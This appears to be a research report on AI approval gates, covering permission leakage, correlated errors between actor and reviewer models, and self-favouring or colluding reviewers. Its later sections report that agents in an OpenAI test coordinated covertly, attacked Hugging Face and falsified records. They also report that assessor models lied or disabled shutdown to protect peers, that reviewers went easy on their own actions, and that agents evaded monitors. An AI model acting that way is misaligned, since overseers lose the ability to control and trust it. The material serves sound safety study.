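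The rates are approximate. A DeepSeek model both wrote the continuations and judged them. A person who checked ten verdicts on the question-only audits disagreed with three, because the agent had edited only comments or documentation. The 1% to 6% rate for a colleague's login may understate the risk, since in some audits the agent never came across the login.

### Permissions that no task needs

AmPermBench tests only actions that an agent chose to attempt. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested which actions a gate would approve if an agent attempted them. They took 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, a security benchmark with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tools. For each task, they generated tool calls that the task didn't need, such as paying the wrong account or reading an unrelated file, and recorded whether the gate would approve them.

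Their main measure, leakage, gives more weight to more harmful calls:

**leakage = total weight of the unneeded calls approved / total weight of all unneeded calls**

An unneeded call that only reads the user's own data has a weight of 1. An irreversible action that affects other people or money has a weight of 27.

Claude Code's auto mode had a leakage of 0.30, while the four other gates in the study scored between 0.08 and 0.11 with the same model making the decisions. Auto mode was only slightly tighter than a simple list of the tools each task needed, which scored 0.36. Such a list doesn't limit how the agent uses the tools, so if a task involves a payment, the agent can pay anyone. Auto mode also approved every call needed for 74 of the 581 attacks tested, though those attacks would still have failed if the agent had ignored the attacker's instructions.

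However, auto mode refused only four to eight of 316 calls that the tasks permitted, and it reduced the share of tasks completed by 3.4 percentage points. The gate with the lowest leakage refused 17 of the same calls and reduced completion by 11.3 points.

An unneeded call isn't necessarily dangerous. Sharma and colleagues count an unnecessary look at the user's bank balance as excess, but auto mode is meant to stop only harmful calls. Without the weights, auto mode's leakage would be 0.54, so it blocked a larger share of the more harmful calls. 73% of the labels came only from Sharma and colleagues' own rules, without confirmation from AgentDojo. Because they tested a coding tool on banking and travel tasks, the exact score may not apply to programming.

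To test auto mode, the researchers had to make the agent propose each call, so they put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. Anthropic mostly intends auto mode to allow what the user clearly asks for. But as a result, text that wrongly appears to come from the user could authorise almost anything that a hard denial doesn't forbid.

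## When reviewer and actor share the same blind spots

A reviewer may miss a harmful action for the same reason that the actor proposed it. Suppose the actor and reviewer both learned from outdated documentation that a command only lists old files, but the current version also deletes them. The actor would propose the command as a harmless check, and the reviewer would approve it.

The argument for adding a second model goes like this:

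1. The actor sometimes proposes a harmful action.
2. The reviewer recognises most harmful actions.
3. The reviewer's mistakes don't tend to fall on the same cases as the actor's.
4. Very few harmful actions will therefore get past both models.

A company can check the first two premises by testing each model separately. The third premise is the weak one, and it is easy to assume without noticing, for example by measuring a reviewer's miss rate on a general set of dangers and expecting the same rate in deployment. In deployment, the reviewer has to catch one particular actor's mistakes. In Claude Code and Codex, that actor normally comes from the same company as the reviewer, and it can be the same model.

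### How much a correlation costs

Let a be the share of cases on which the actor errs, and r the share that the reviewer would misjudge, by approving a bad action or blocking a good one. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on a × r of all cases. If they are correlated, the share is:

**both wrong = a × r + φ × √[a(1 − a) × r(1 − r)]**

The symbol φ (phi) stands for the correlation between two yes-or-no events. It is zero when the events are independent and positive when they coincide more often than chance would produce. Dividing by a gives the share of the actor's errors that the reviewer misses:

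**share missed = r + φ × √[(1 − a) × r(1 − r) / a]**

Suppose the actor errs on 5% of cases and the reviewer would misjudge 10%:

| Correlation (φ) | Both wrong, per 10,000 cases | Share of the actor's errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 181 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 377 | 75% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 500 | 100% |

In every row the reviewer misjudges 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, so its accuracy is 90%. The rows differ only in how many of those 1,000 cases the actor also gets wrong, which a test of the reviewer alone can't measure.

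The correlation can't reach 1 in this example because the reviewer errs twice as often as the actor. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the maximum as √[a(1 − r) / (r(1 − a))] when a is the smaller error rate. With the same correlation, the reviewer also misses a larger share of the actor's errors when the actor errs less often. If the actor erred on 1% of cases, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that the reviewer missed about 70% of the actor's errors. A correlation measured for one pair of models is therefore of little use for judging another pair with different error rates.

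The mistakes of an actor and its reviewer can be positively correlated even if the two models share no blind spot. A lenient reviewer rarely blocks good actions, so most of its mistakes are wrong approvals, which can happen only where the actor has erred. Better evidence of a shared blind spot would be that a reviewer misses its own model's errors more often than equally hard-to-spot errors by another model.

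### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the programs' outputs determines each result. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran it on a million more.

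The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and eight failed at once on two of those. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities, so the overlap wasn't a product of one university's teaching.

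About half of the faults affected more than one program. One such fault was in the check for whether three points lie on a straight line. Three such points form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. The students shared faults because they found the same part of the problem hard, not because they copied each other.

Differences in case difficulty can produce a large correlation between two models' errors, even if the models have nothing in common. Suppose the same actor and reviewer have overall error rates of 5% and 10%, and one case in ten is hard. The actor errs on 41% of the hard cases and 1% of the easy ones, while the reviewer errs on 55% and 5%. Within each group, their errors are independent. The reviewer still misses 46% of the actor's errors, because most of those errors are on hard cases, where the reviewer is also weak.

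Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem. They concluded that extra versions might improve reliability less than the theory predicted, not that extra versions were useless. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton later showed that several versions can still give useful gains without independence. A reviewer can also be useful without being independent of the actor. In the first example, a reviewer with a correlation of 0.5 still catches a quarter of the actor's errors.

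### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

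Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the other wrong options. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't a miss rate and can't go into the formula as φ. When the only answers are yes and no, two models that are both wrong always agree, so a company with an approval gate needs to know how often both are wrong.

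After Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy and other traits, two models from the same company shared more wrong answers than two from different companies, but only by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard and two on HELM. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using another company's best model as the reviewer may therefore remove only part of the overlap.

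Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the other models' answers. The judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A reviewer fails in the same way when it approves code based on a misconception it shares.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure, called CAPA, counts only the agreement beyond what chance would produce:

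**CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 1%, so they would agree on about 65% by chance. If they agree on 79%, CAPA is about 0.4. A CAPA of 0 means they agree no more than models with unrelated errors would, and 1 means complete agreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so a near tie doesn't count as a complete disagreement.

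Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was more accurate, by 51% to 41%. Shared mistakes could explain much of this result, because a judge without an answer key has no basis for rejecting a wrong answer that it would have given itself. A judge may also favour work that resembles its own.

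In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more alike as models became more accurate. They compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers, so the trend doesn't come from companies reusing their own models. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier, and neither shows what causes the similarity. If the trend has continued, today's best reviewers make fewer mistakes than earlier ones, but a larger proportion of those mistakes are ones that today's best actors also make.

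### Pairs of judges on agent actions

Yang tested the same idea on 1,119 actions like those that reach an approval gate. A gate should block 560 of them. Four language models and a set of 174 fixed rules each judged every action. The rules match dangerous patterns in the action's text.

Two of the judges, a Claude Haiku model and a Claude Opus model, each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If their misses had been independent, about six would have overlapped, but 29 did. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it 49% of the time.

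The fixed rules were less accurate on their own, missing 13.4%. But they missed only seven (12%) of the 59 actions that the Opus judge had missed, close to the rate expected if the rules and the judge erred independently. When Yang counted a referral to a person as a miss, the median correlation was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.01 for a judge paired with the rules.

Yang added a judge from another company, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as those judges' misses overlapped with one another. Pairs that included an OpenAI model seemed slightly more independent, but Yang had incomplete records of how that model's verdicts were collected.

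Yang also measured how much each layer added to every possible group of three judges. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 actions that the judges had missed, while a fourth judge caught 22. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught no further actions that all three judges in any group had missed, so they didn't make the gate safer.

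Yang estimates that difficult cases account for 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on how difficulty is measured. The rest could reflect similar training or difficulty that the measure didn't capture.

The evidence for the rules is weaker than it looks. Their developers had adjusted them using most of the test data. The rules missed 52.9% on a set of cloud-computing actions they weren't designed for and 77% on another team's collection of risky commands, where their misses also overlapped more with the judges'. Yang therefore concludes only that the main test found no correlation, not that the rules are independent of the judges.

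Yang's test compares judges with one another on prepared test cases, and doesn't include an actor that proposes dangerous actions by mistake. But an actor that checks its own plan works much like a first judge. It removes the dangers it can recognise, and a similar reviewer would probably also miss those that remain.

### A different model or a better one?

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using a different model as the reviewer helps with code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed their own and each other's programs for 116 medium and hard programming contest problems. The reviewing model read the problem and the draft, couldn't run the code, and had to return a final program.

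| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

Claude fixed more of GPT-5.5's faulty drafts than GPT-5.5 did, but Claude was also the stronger programmer, solving 91% of the problems alone against 72% for GPT-5.5. If switching to a different model helped regardless of that model's ability, GPT-5.5 should have fixed more of Claude's ten faulty drafts than Claude did. Each fixed three, so there is no sign of a benefit here, though ten drafts are too few to rule one out.

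GPT-5.5 also fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, so most of them were closer to slips than blind spots. A second reading by the same model can catch slips, but no number of rereadings will reveal a blind spot. Claude's drafts contained fewer errors that either model could fix, perhaps because Claude had already checked its work more thoroughly. If actors keep improving at checking their own work, a same-model reviewer will have fewer slips to catch.

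These results don't transfer directly to approval gates, because a gate's reviewer can only approve or reject an action. The reviewers here could replace a whole program, and GPT-5.5 broke several of Claude's working drafts by doing so.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers on planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. Song compared ten ways of reviewing them over 900 sessions, using Claude itself, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

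One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). Single runs varied a lot, and this comparison used one of the best combinations of runs. But even the worst mixed pair found 44.7%, more than the best pair of Claude reviews.

The two models still missed many of the same errors. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed the same 65. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common. The correlation between their misses was about 0.31.

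Song couldn't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a better one. On the 29 artifacts with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The weakest Gemini model, although from another company, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

Reviewing the work in a new session did little to improve the reviews. Song scored each review on both the share of errors it found and the share of its findings that were right. Claude scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the conversation that had produced the work, and the difference wasn't significant. A new session removes the earlier conversation, but the model keeps everything it learned in training.

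The experiment's records have serious problems, which Song discloses:

- The reviews by Claude have no raw output. The session that ran them copied the results into files, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp.
- In one run, 92% of the descriptions of errors appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded that run but couldn't verify the others.
- GPT-5.4 could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. None of its findings mentions an answer file, but that doesn't rule out access.
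- A program decided which findings matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It looked for Korean keywords, while 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main run were in English, so it may have given Claude too little credit.

The language problem lowers the Claude pair's score more than the mixed pair's, so it could have produced part of the main result. Song's experiment is therefore weak evidence that a different model finds different errors, and even weaker evidence of how many it finds.

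### Who reviews whom on GitHub

Many AI-written changes already get a review from the product that wrote them. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 public pull requests with both an AI author and at least one AI review. The same product wrote and reviewed the change in 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269 (some had both kinds of review).

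How often a product reviews its own pull requests varies widely between products. Copilot reviewed about 96% of the Copilot pull requests in the data, and Codex reviewed 54% of its own. Pull requests from Claude Code and Cursor almost always got their AI review from another product. The most common cross-product pair was Codex as author and Copilot as reviewer.

Of the four products with enough data, Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q commented more on their own pull requests than on those from other products. We might expect the reverse if they went easy on their own work. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those from other products. Codex showed almost no difference.

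These counts can't show whether the reviewers missed fewer faults. Same-product pull requests may have been larger or contained more mistakes. A reviewer could also leave eight comments about variable names and overlook a security hole. To calculate a miss rate, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb would have needed to know which faults each change contained, and public records don't include that. The higher averages also came mainly from a few pull requests with very many comments.

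Two products can also run on the same model, and one product can offer several models. So when Copilot reviews Cursor's code, a model could be reviewing its own work, and when Copilot reviews code that Copilot wrote, the writer and reviewer could be unrelated models. The data end in April 2026, before Copilot's approvals could count towards a merge, so the reviews were closer to advice than approval.

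### What makes a second check independent

A different model is worth adding if it catches errors that the current reviewer misses. A company can test this by giving several candidates the actor's confirmed errors and counting how many each one catches that the current reviewer missed. The most accurate candidate won't always add the most. In the earlier example, a reviewer with a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.2 missed 36% of the actor's errors. A weaker reviewer that erred on 20% of cases, but independently of the actor, would miss only 20%. It would also block 20% of the good actions, compared with about 9% for the stronger reviewer. In practice, a weak model's errors are unlikely to be fully independent of the actor's, because the same cases are hard for every model.

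Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't help if the reviewer lacks a fact it needs. If an agent proposes to delete old branches and nothing in the record shows who owns them, models from three different companies would all have to guess. A program that looks up who last worked on each branch on the server would help more than any of those models. Claude Code's `git status` check supplies a missing fact in the same way.

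Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested how much it helps to give AI models that approve payments different sources of information. Some models checked a payment against the invoice, and others checked it against the company's supplier records or the supplier's website. False information in one source misled only the models that read that source, so three models reading the same forged invoice offered little more protection than one. Requiring approval from models using at least two different sources between them blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule based on counting votes blocked 7.4% and was no safer.

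This approach suits payments because companies already keep separate records of them, but a shell command often has no second record to compare it with. The actor and reviewer may also rely on the same incorrect source. Claude Code's reviewer and agent both read the project's instructions, so if those instructions describe the live database as a test copy, both models may treat it as a test copy.

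A check that doesn't use a model can avoid these shared mistakes. A database will block a deletion from an account without delete permission, however harmless the deletion looks to the actor and the reviewer. In Zanolini's experiment, one planted note made so many models reject correct payments that every model still approving them relied on the same source. No method of combining the models' verdicts could then be both safe and reliable, but adding a simple program that compared the payment details solved the problem.

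Such a check is only as independent as the person or model that wrote it. Suppose a user asks for code that deletes orders older than 90 days, but the actor's code deletes orders from the last 90 days. If the actor also writes the tests, they may confirm the mistake. Tests that somebody else wrote from the original request would probably catch it. Fixed rules also stop only the dangers their authors foresaw, which is why Yang's rules did so badly on cloud services.

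Fixed rules are the best choice for dangers that people can describe in advance, and a lookup is better when the decision depends on a fact the software can retrieve. Neither can settle what a user meant by "clean up old branches", and a second model wouldn't help if it had only the same four words to interpret. The user is the independent source in that case, so a reviewer that can't tell whether the user agreed to a deletion should ask them.

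## Favouring its own work, and collusion

A blind spot that the actor and reviewer share is only one explanation for a wrong approval. The reviewer may also be capable of recognising the fault and approve it anyway. Suppose an agent submits a code change that fixes a bug but also switches off the log of what agents do, and a reviewer running on the same model approves it. There are three possible explanations:

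- **Shared error:** the reviewer doesn't recognise the fault. Like the actor, it takes the line that switches off the log for harmless tidying.
- **Leniency:** the reviewer recognises the fault but judges it mildly, because the work is its own or looks like its own.
- **Collusion:** the reviewer recognises the fault and passes it to serve an aim it shares with the actor, such as keeping the agents' actions out of sight.

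The approval looks the same in each case. To tell the explanations apart, somebody has to repeat the review and change one thing about it:

| Change to the review | Shared error | Leniency | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label names a different author | Same verdict | Stricter verdict if the label caused the leniency; same verdict if the style or the conversation did | Stricter verdict if the reviewer believes the label |
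| The same reviewer judges the action outside the gate, in a new conversation | Still finds no fault | Judges the fault more harshly, unless the style caused the leniency | Names the fault, unless it suspects a test |
| An unrelated model reviews the action | Finds the fault, unless the case is hard for every model | Finds the fault | Finds the fault, unless it shares the aim |

Asking the reviewer again outside the gate is the best test for a shared error, because a model that can't detect a fault in one setting shouldn't detect it in another. Verdicts also vary from run to run, so the test needs many repetitions.

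A reviewer's leniency towards its own work is hard to tell apart from collusion, because both can disappear when the label or the setting changes. One difference is that a lenient reviewer can be expected to excuse any fault in its own work, even a trivial slip, and a colluding reviewer only the faults that serve the shared aim, so a single approval isn't enough to distinguish them.

### Models that prefer their own text

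The early evidence for leniency comes from summaries of news articles. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise two sets of 1,000 articles. Each model then chose the better of two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which.

The models tended to choose their own summaries. A difference in quality can't fully explain this, because when two models each choose their own summary of the same article, at least one of them must be wrong.

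The models could also recognise their own writing to some extent. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. After training on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The trained models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation doesn't prove it. When they labelled the summaries and swapped the labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary that carried their own name. This happened in only one of the two collections, and Llama 2 showed no clear effect in either. Reversing the order of the two summaries also changed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

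A model might favour its own style without recognising the author. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wataoka and colleagues traced this preference to familiarity. Models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and they find their own text predictable. If that is right, removing the author's name wouldn't remove the preference, and a sister model with a similar style might get higher scores too.

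Familiarity with a model's style probably matters more when reviewing code than commands. A force-push looks much the same whichever model proposes it, but a long code change reflects the style of the model that wrote it. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from what its command reviewer sees, which also removes most of the stylistic cues.

### The same patch in a different part of the conversation

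Choosing between two summaries is a matter of taste, but a reviewer at a gate judges a single action that may be plainly wrong. Khullar and colleagues tested something closer to that. They had ten models rate code changes and tool actions, and varied where the action appeared:

- In the baseline, the user presented the action in a new conversation.
- In the "previous turn" version, the action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating.
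- In the "same turn" version, the model produced the action and rated it in one reply.

One experiment used patches for real software issues, which the researchers could check by running each project's tests. They used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a better rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

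When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as an earlier message in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. At 0.89, GPT-5 would rate a faulty patch above a correct one in about 11 of 100 pairs, compared with one in 100 at 0.99. The ratings rose mostly for faulty patches, where a generous rating does the most harm.

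A second experiment tested approval directly. The researchers planted comments in the code that appeared to come from its maintainers and encouraged insecure practices, such as building database queries in a way attackers can exploit. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed this advice, then asked the model whether to approve the pull request. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own work.

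In a simulated office where an agent could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated an actual leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but rated the same leak 0 when it appeared as the model's own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

These reversals are good evidence against shared error, because the model could identify the danger when the same action appeared elsewhere. They don't show why it gave the lenient rating. It may have detected the leak but discounted it, or it may not have closely checked an action it had already taken. Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating insecure code and found no consistent effect on the bias.

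Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. When the patch appeared in a new conversation, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias came mainly from the model's place in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the formats that implied Claude had written them, its AUROC stayed at 0.99.

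A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on somebody else's code could get an excellent result and miss the agent's bias towards its own work. Moving the action into a new conversation for review removes most of this bias. The gates in Claude Code and Codex use a separate reviewer, which should give them much of this protection. The risk is greater when a developer asks the agent whether its last action was safe. This is tempting because the software can reuse computation already done for the conversation.

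The tasks in these experiments were short and simple, and the bias didn't appear for every model in every setting. Its size in a session with hundreds of tool calls is unknown.

### Telling Claude that Claude wrote it

Anthropic has a particular reason to test for favouritism because it uses Claude models to assess the behaviour of other Claude models. Anthropic describes the concern as one model colluding with another "intentionally or accidentally" in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety tests.

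In the test, a weaker Claude model produced records of agents at work, some with unacceptable behaviour such as misleading the user or expanding the agent's own permissions. The models under test then scored how safe the behaviour was. Anthropic told them that either Claude or another company's model had produced the record, and compared the scores.

Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favoured records with the Claude label, especially when its instructions included a reminder that it was Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points out of ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6, auto mode's reviewer in March, fell between Haiku and the Opus models, and its favouritism was noticeable in three of the four versions of the test.

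Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a similar test from September, in which every record contained unacceptable behaviour. Mythos 5.1 gave the same record a more lenient score when it thought Claude was responsible. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind, though the average difference was only 0.1 points out of ten.

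The 



spread of the differences matters more than their average. A bias of 0.1 points would hardly matter at a gate if it were even across records, because it would change only the closest decisions. If the same average came from one record in 90 moving by nine points while the rest didn't change, the gate would occasionally approve an obviously bad action.

Anthropic chose a weaker model to write the April records so that the test would measure only the effect of the label. The test therefore can't detect leniency towards a familiar style or towards an action the reviewer has just taken itself. A model could pass Anthropic's test and still show the bias that Khullar and colleagues found. Hiding the actor's name from a reviewer is easy, but for the same reason it may not help much.

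### Agents that cooperated without instructions

Collusion is a more demanding explanation than leniency because it requires the model to have an aim. It doesn't necessarily require messages, since a model could approve any work it believes came from another copy of itself because it expects the copy to do the same. Khullar and colleagues describe this possibility as a hypothesis and cite several earlier works that raise it.

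AI control is a field that designs safeguards for models that may be working against their overseers. Its experiments have shown that models can sometimes get deliberate sabotage past an AI monitor. A monitor that is deceived in this way is not colluding, because a colluding reviewer would detect the sabotage and approve it anyway.

The best evidence that copies of a model can cooperate on their own comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing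 AI models.

Nobody had told the agents to cooperate. One agent set up the board after it noticed traces of others in a shared store of software packages. Agents could post by creating folders in the store, which required only the permissions needed to install packages. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they had a common interest in finding a way to cheat the test's scoring. But some ran experiments that risked failing their own task, because the results might help the others. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined the attack. They recognised that it was outside their task and unethical, but expected it to help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers". However, METR also describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused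 to take part.

The incident shows that agents can find each other and pursue a common aim without being told to. It doesn't show a reviewer colluding with an actor, because METR describes the participants as agents taking the test, not as reviewers of one another's actions. The agents expected an AI model to check their work and looked for ways to deceive it or tamper with it, although OpenAI wasn't running such a reviewer.

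METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test, to search the agents' records for tampering, and it missed several cases. METR attributes this mostly to the complexity of the tampering and partly to gaps in the records, which would make the misses ordinary errors. Still, a miss is hard to interpret when the reviewer and the actor are the same model.

### Assessors that protect a colleague

A more direct test asks one model to assess another and gives the assessor a reason to lie. Potter and colleagues created such a test in 2026, and *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026) reports an independent repetition with five models, one each from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot and OpenAI.

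In one scenario, the assessor model scores 20 answers from another AI agent. The answers are bad enough to fail, and a low score will get the agent shut down. The assessor is also told about its past collaboration with the agent, including a trust rating of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of ten. In another scenario, the assessor grades the agent's financial results from A to C, and the honest grade, a C, leads to shutdown. Other scenarios give the assessor a chance to disable the shutdown mechanism or copy the agent's files to safety.

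The assessors tended to protect the agent, and did so more when they had worked well with it. The replication used 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and trust rating, which was enough to confirm the direction of the effect but not its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

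At least one model, Kimi K2.5, knew it was going against its instructions when it protected the other agent. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini classify Kimi K2.5's written reasoning. In 99% of the runs where it protected the other agent against its instructions, it had recognised the conflict and given a reason for going ahead. Some models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, instead refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. An open refusal is much less dangerous than a false score because people can see it.

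The result comes close to collusion, since the assessor knowingly gives a dishonest answer. But the assessed agent has no part in the decision, so the assessor may be acting out of its own concern for a colleague rather than a shared aim. To test whether this concern applied only to AI, the researchers replaced the agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Four models protected the human about as much as the agent. The motive therefore looks more like reluctance to harm a colleague than loyalty to other AI models.

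A reviewer at an approval gate has less reason for that reluctance, because a blocked actor normally just tries something else, whereas in these tests an honest score would end the agent's existence. The tests also gave the assessor a description of its relationship with the agent, while a gate's reviewer may have no information about the actor's past. The risk would be more realistic if a company used AI reviewers to decide which agents to retire, or if the reviewer learned that too many denials would shut an agent down.

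### OpenAI's warning about scheming

Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review, OpenAI's reviewer, shouldn't be understood as "a mechanism for protecting against model scheming". A scheming model strategically conceals its aims, and it could write a request for permission that looks harmless.

In the earlier example, the scheming agent might split its change in two. The first pull request would move the logging settings to a new file, supposedly to make them easier to maintain, and the second would delete that file as unused. A careful, honest reviewer might approve both, so the warning applies even if the reviewer has no hidden aim of its own. A colluding reviewer would make the problem worse, because the actor wouldn't need a convincing disguise.

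Trębacz and colleagues recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it acts). This worked well for METR, which learned much of what it knows about the agents' motives from their reasoning. The agents tried hard to falsify the record of their actions but did little to disguise their reasoning.

Future models' reasoning may be harder to monitor. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The tests measured what the model could do when asked, not whether it hides its reasoning in ordinary use.

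### What the records of a gate leave open

Nobody has documented collusion between an actor and a reviewer in a deployed approval gate. Misread consent, missing facts and shared errors can explain the known wrong approvals without it. Collusion would also require the reviewer to recognise the actor as an ally, identify an aim worth serving and conceal its reasons, all within a single short review.

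An actor often has easier ways to get past a reviewer than colluding with it, such as switching off the review. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found very rare cases in which the model started sub-agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

These are reasons to think collusion is currently rare, but the lack of documented cases adds little to them, because collusion is hard to identify from a gate's log. The log typically contains the action, the verdict and perhaps a short explanation. All three causes lead to the same entry, an approved bad action, so finding one isn't evidence for any cause over the others. Most approvals in Claude Code have no explanation, and when there is one, a colluding reviewer could write the same thing as a mistaken reviewer.

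Even a pattern across many approvals would be ambiguous. A reviewer that repeatedly approved changes that weakened logging might be colluding, or it might be failing to recognise the changes as harmful. Monitoring by another model of the same family might not settle the question, because a model that would collude with related models when reviewing their actions might also collude with them in a later audit.

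Positive results need caution too. Khullar and colleagues point out that their models behaved in some ways like colluding reviewers, although they were very unlikely to be scheming. If a company's reviewer approved faults from the company's own model but condemned the same faults elsewhere, that would be good evidence against shared error, but it wouldn't prove that the models were working together.

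Access to a model's internal activity might eventually help. Anthropic has a tool that translates this activity into ordinary language, and has applied it to records of concerning behaviour, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In some cases, the model internally represented an action as against the rules while describing it as routine. In others, it represented the user as having approved something they had not. The same method could in principle show whether a reviewer had registered a fault in an action before approving it, though the investigator that interprets the tool's output is itself based on Claude.

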